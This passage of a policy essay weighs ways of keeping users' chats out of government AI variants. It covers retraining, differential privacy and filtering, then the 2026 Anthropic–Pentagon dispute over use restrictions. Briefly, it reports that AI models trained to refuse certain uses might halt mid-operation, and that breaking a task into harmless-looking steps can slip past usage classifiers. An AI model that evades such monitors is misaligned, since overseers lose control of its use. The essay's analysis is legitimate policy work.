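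Researchers have proposed a stricter version called proof of training data. Before training, the company fixes a list of all the data in order, for instance by giving the auditor a coded fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the list. During training, it saves copies of the weights at regular intervals. The auditor later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy with the listed data, and checks that the result matches the next copy. If the company had slipped chats into 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 randomly chosen ones would catch it with a probability of

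1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

With 1,000 intervals, that means repeating 6% of the work. Banaei and colleagues' experiment suggests that repeating a stage is practical for a small model whose recipe is public. One weakness of the check is that computers doing this arithmetic in parallel don't give exactly the same result each time. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a few hidden chats might fit within that tolerance.

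An accurate list of training data can also mislead, because developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote. If the consumer model wrote the examples for the government variant, the list would contain no consumer chats, but the variant could still learn some of what the consumer model had learned from them. An auditor should therefore ask which models produced any artificial text in the list and what those models had trained on.

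### One provider, three options

Suppose a provider used 100 units of compute to train its consumer model, 90 for pretraining on web text and 10 for later training that included user chats. (These figures are invented.) The provider wants to sell a variant to the German border police and is considering three ways to deal with the chats.

The developer can retrain the model without the chats. Because it saved a copy of the weights after pretraining, it only has to repeat the later stage, at a cost of about 10 units per release. If the chats had gone into pretraining, it would need a second model at a cost of close to 100 units, unless it had designed the first with removable parts.

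The company can use differential privacy. Applying it to all of training would cost well over 100 units for a model of the same size and produce a model the police would not buy. Applying it only to the later stage is more realistic, but Google's VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, since the web text from the earlier stage stays unprotected. The warning matters less for the woman's chats, which are in the protected stage, than for people whose details the company scraped.

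A company can also copy its finished consumer model for the police and filter the copy's outputs. This takes almost no compute and barely reduces the model's abilities. But to block users' sentences, the filter has to compare outputs with a list of those sentences or their fingerprints. The company would have to install that list on the police's own servers, and the police could turn the filter off. The filter also wouldn't stop the model from giving the same information in new words, such as the date of a user's brother's hearing.

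| Option | Extra compute | Effect on ability | What reaches the police | What an auditor could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the later stage without chats | About 10 units | Loses what only the chats taught | Nothing from the chats | Data lists, with sample reruns |
| Differential privacy throughout | Well over 100 | About five years behind | Skill, and facts that many records repeat | Noise, batch sampling and shrinking, from code and logs |
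| Differential privacy for the chat stage | More than 10 | Some loss, perhaps large for personal text | The same, plus anything memorized from the web | The same, for that stage |
| Copy and filter | Almost none | Almost none | Everything | Whether the filter catches test sentences |

An auditor could check the privacy settings with ordinary software. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes free tools for calculating ε and auditing a model during training. For a copied model, the auditor could easily confirm that its weights match the consumer model's, but this would show only that the chats had influenced both.

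Retraining the later stage is the best choice for this provider because it is the only one of the three options that removes the skill as well as the records, and the compute is affordable. The larger cost is probably maintaining a second set of training data, tests and safety checks for every release.

How much ability the variant would lose is uncertain, but Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories give some indication. A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines handled them as well as an ordinary model about 65% of the way through training, because it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories. The border police's variant would likewise learn a good deal about debt letters from web text.

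The size of that loss also shows how far the broad claim in premise 2 holds, as in the case of the refugee dialect. The company has no good reason to leave the chats in if the loss is small, but it has the strongest commercial reason to resist the remedy if the loss is large. To settle the argument, a company could train the model with and without the chats and publish the difference.

### Where separation stops

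Retraining would satisfy the woman if she objected only to the use of her chats. It would not satisfy people whose forum posts went into pretraining. Excluding those posts would cost far more, and the model would lose much of its everyday German. The provider could replace some of that text by paying people to write or by licensing text from publishers who agree to the sale. Each step would make the variant less dependent on contested data but more expensive, and no technical measure can determine how far the provider should go.

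Her brother has another complaint. Even if the company removed every record about him, the police would still have his asylum file, and the variant would still read it and rate him. Bogen and colleagues make the general point that removing data doesn't control what people later do with a model. The company could truthfully describe a variant as fully separate if it had never trained on consumers' words, but that variant might rate him just as unfairly.

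## Limiting what agencies may do with the model

A use restriction is a contract term or policy that limits what a customer may do with a model, whatever the model has learned. It could address the complaint that technical separation leaves open, because it could forbid the border police to rate the woman's brother with any model. If such restrictions worked, a company could deliver the model and still protect people, and the second half of premise 5 would be false. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over how much of this control a company can keep.

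### How the dispute began

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's account of the facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy was already looser than the public one in January 2026. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department wanted a clause allowing all lawful uses instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

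Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the department that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and did not consider it reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In his public *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) added that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases, but he supported using it for lawful foreign intelligence.

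On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

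Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic wanted to constrain the department beyond what the law requires and to have an approval role in operations. The claim about approval referred to a proposal that the department call the company when it needed an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. Michael also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during a military operation. He warned that the company might disable or alter the model in the middle of a war.

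### The two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. One statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The second definition is easier to apply to an American company that is uncooperative but not hostile.

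The California court ruled under the first statute on 27 August. It held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and exceeded its powers under the statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that Michael had written to Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, which seems inconsistent with suspecting it of sabotage.

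On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then left the department unsure the model would perform as needed. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

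On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November.

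Even if Anthropic won completely, agencies would not have to accept use restrictions. The California court said the department may choose any AI vendor it likes, and Anthropic never argued otherwise. The litigation concerns how severely the government may punish a company for insisting on its terms.

### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract wording that OpenAI published lets the department use the company's system "for all lawful purposes". The original surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this wording did not stop the department from using personal data bought from brokers.

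After criticism, OpenAI and the department added stricter language in early March. Under the new language, the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI says the department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the system. The Intercept (2026) thought the company's muddled messaging that week raised more questions than it answered.

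| Terms | Operative words | People protected |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's standard clause | "any lawful use" | Anyone the law protects |
| Anthropic's restriction | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | Americans |
| OpenAI's original clause | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | US persons |
| OpenAI's amended clause | Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | US persons and nationals |

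OpenAI's amended clause is narrower than Anthropic's restriction because it covers only intentional surveillance, but broader because the surveillance need not be "mass", so it could protect a single person in the United States. It also appears to forbid tracking Americans with purchased data, which agencies consider lawful. The Pentagon therefore seems to have accepted a limit from OpenAI that goes beyond the law, only days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on one.

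A government lawyer could dispute that reading, because the clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws" and so might prohibit only what those laws already prohibit. The sentence about purchased data counts against this interpretation, under which it would add very little. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what "deliberate" and "intentional" mean for Americans whose information turns up incidentally in a large dataset. If an analyst searches a purchased file for foreigners and the model also summarises information about thousands of Americans, the department could say that it never intended to watch them.

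Hegseth's order of 9 January also covers the department's contracts with Google and xAI, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. This suggests that neither company fought for a similar ban, but doesn't show what their contracts say about surveillance. A promise in a company's general policy would matter little if the contract overrides it.

### Whom the words leave out

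The agency's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret what "lawful" means, and the meaning changes whenever the law does. In February, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If every form of it were illegal, Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance would have ruled out nothing the department could lawfully do. The two sides disagreed because much of what Anthropic feared is legal. Amodei argued that AI can assemble the records that agencies buy into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

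If "domestic" refers to a place, it protects everyone in the United States, including the Ohio woman's brother while he waits for asylum. He is excluded if it refers only to Americans. In his public statement, Amodei opposes "mass domestic surveillance", which fits either reading, while the court's description of the contract mentions only Americans. OpenAI's amended clause excludes the brother by adding "of U.S. persons and nationals". His sister, a citizen, is protected under all these versions.

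None of the contracts protects the woman in Germany. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, which could include her messages if an American agency intercepted them. The companies trained on her chats just as they did on Americans' chats. The contracts therefore protect an American who has never used a chatbot but not a German whose conversations improved one. Under purpose limitation, protection would follow the data, whatever the nationality of the person who supplied it.

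Privacy International argues that a consumer company would look ridiculous if its privacy policy said that it would not protect foreigners, and sees no reason to accept the same discrimination in a military contract. Defenders of the distinction can answer that foreign intelligence is by definition about foreigners, and that a term protecting everyone would stop agencies from doing their lawful work. This is a good argument against banning all surveillance of foreigners, but a weaker one against banning mass surveillance of them, because agencies can investigate particular people without watching entire populations.

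OpenAI's published red lines offer foreigners slightly more protection. One of them, reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, rules out "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit systems, and has no nationality limit. If a similar term bound the border police, the brother could argue that an automatic risk rating is such a decision. The police would reply that an officer makes the decision and uses the rating only as advice.

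A company could try to protect the people whose data trained its model by naming them as a group. But the agency would then have to know who they were, and the company would have to hand over a list of its users, a far worse disclosure than delivering the weights. A workable term would have to protect everyone by banning types of use, as the list of forbidden uses considered earlier does.

### Who could enforce a restriction

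Anthropic could do little to enforce the terms it fought for. The California court found that the policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, directly observe how it uses Claude, or switch off a deployed model. It would have to learn of a breach from the press, a whistleblower or the customer.

Asking how the model was used turned out to be risky. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor that worked with the department. Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. The department still listed the episode among its reasons for distrust, and the appeals court relied on the resulting uncertainty. A contract is hard to enforce if the vendor cannot see whether the agency is complying and asking about it counts as evidence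 of disloyalty.

OpenAI takes a technical approach. It runs the model in its own cloud, checks its use with classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests), and has security-cleared engineers working with the department. It criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's approach as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press published. In the passage Privacy International quotes, he points out that a model lacks information about where the data it analyses came from and whether they concern Americans.

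Both criticisms are fair. A classifier with access to the prompts can catch a crude breach that Anthropic would never see, such as an order to follow a named senator. But OpenAI's amended clause depends on nationality and intention, and a table of phone numbers and locations shows neither. Splitting the job into harmless-looking steps, as in the tests that identified forum users, would make a breach even harder to catch.

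A company can also train a model to refuse certain uses, which works even when the company can't see the customer's network. This is the strongest kind of enforcement, and the appeals court counted it against Anthropic. According to Defense News, the opinion accepts the Secretary's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The California record partly answers that concern, because the department tests every Claude model before using it and could discover most refusals in advance, but tests can't cover every situation in a war. If the panel's ruling stands, a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon has reason to keep its restrictions on paper instead of training them into the model, even though it can do least to enforce them there.

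The people whose data trained the model are in a worse position than the company to enforce these limits. Under American contract law, outsiders can usually enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right, and none of the wording quoted above shows that intent. The woman would also have to learn what an agency did on a classified network. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the people who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. In Germany, where the law recognises contracts for the benefit of third parties, a company could give its users an enforceable right against the border police if both the company and the police agreed to it.

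Vendors sometimes enforce their own terms. Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry in 2025 after press reports that the military had used its cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. It could do so because it ran the servers, and the rule it cited prohibited mass surveillance of civilians regardless of nationality. This case is better evidence for use restrictions than anything in the Pentagon dispute. But the calls had already been intercepted and stored, and the people concerned had no say in whether Microsoft acted.

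### Whether a company should set the limits

The government's strongest argument is about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, said that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News. The appeals court's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and if each supplier could set its own rules of war, the rules would change whenever the supplier did.

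In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The concession matters because a company that may refuse to sell can ordinarily offer to sell on conditions, which the customer is free to reject. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, during which it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

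An opponent of the transfer could make a better argument than Anthropic did by saying that the company owes something to the people whose chats trained the model. In the California court's account, Anthropic did not make that claim and relied on the limits of its technology, the gaps in the law and its own values. A company that promised its users it would not let an agency use the model to profile people, and then enforced that promise, would be keeping its word to the people who supplied the data, as a bank does when it asks the police for a warrant, rather than imposing its politics on an elected government.

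That argument supports only the restrictions that a company has promised, and a promise to users would not bind the agency unless the agency accepted it. A company can also abandon its terms under pressure, as Anthropic agreed to do with most of its own. Privacy International prefers legislation to regulate the brokers who collect and sell personal data, so that protection does not depend on a contract or a classifier.

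Whether a limit to lawful use is enough therefore depends on the law in question. US agencies can buy data in bulk that they would need a warrant to demand, so an "any lawful use" clause still allows the most worrying kind of analysis. The same clause in a contract with the German border police would be much more restrictive, because the constitutional limits on automated analysis would apply and a court could enforce them without the vendor's help. The brother in Germany would be safer under a simple promise to obey German law than under Anthropic's restrictions, which were not written to protect him.
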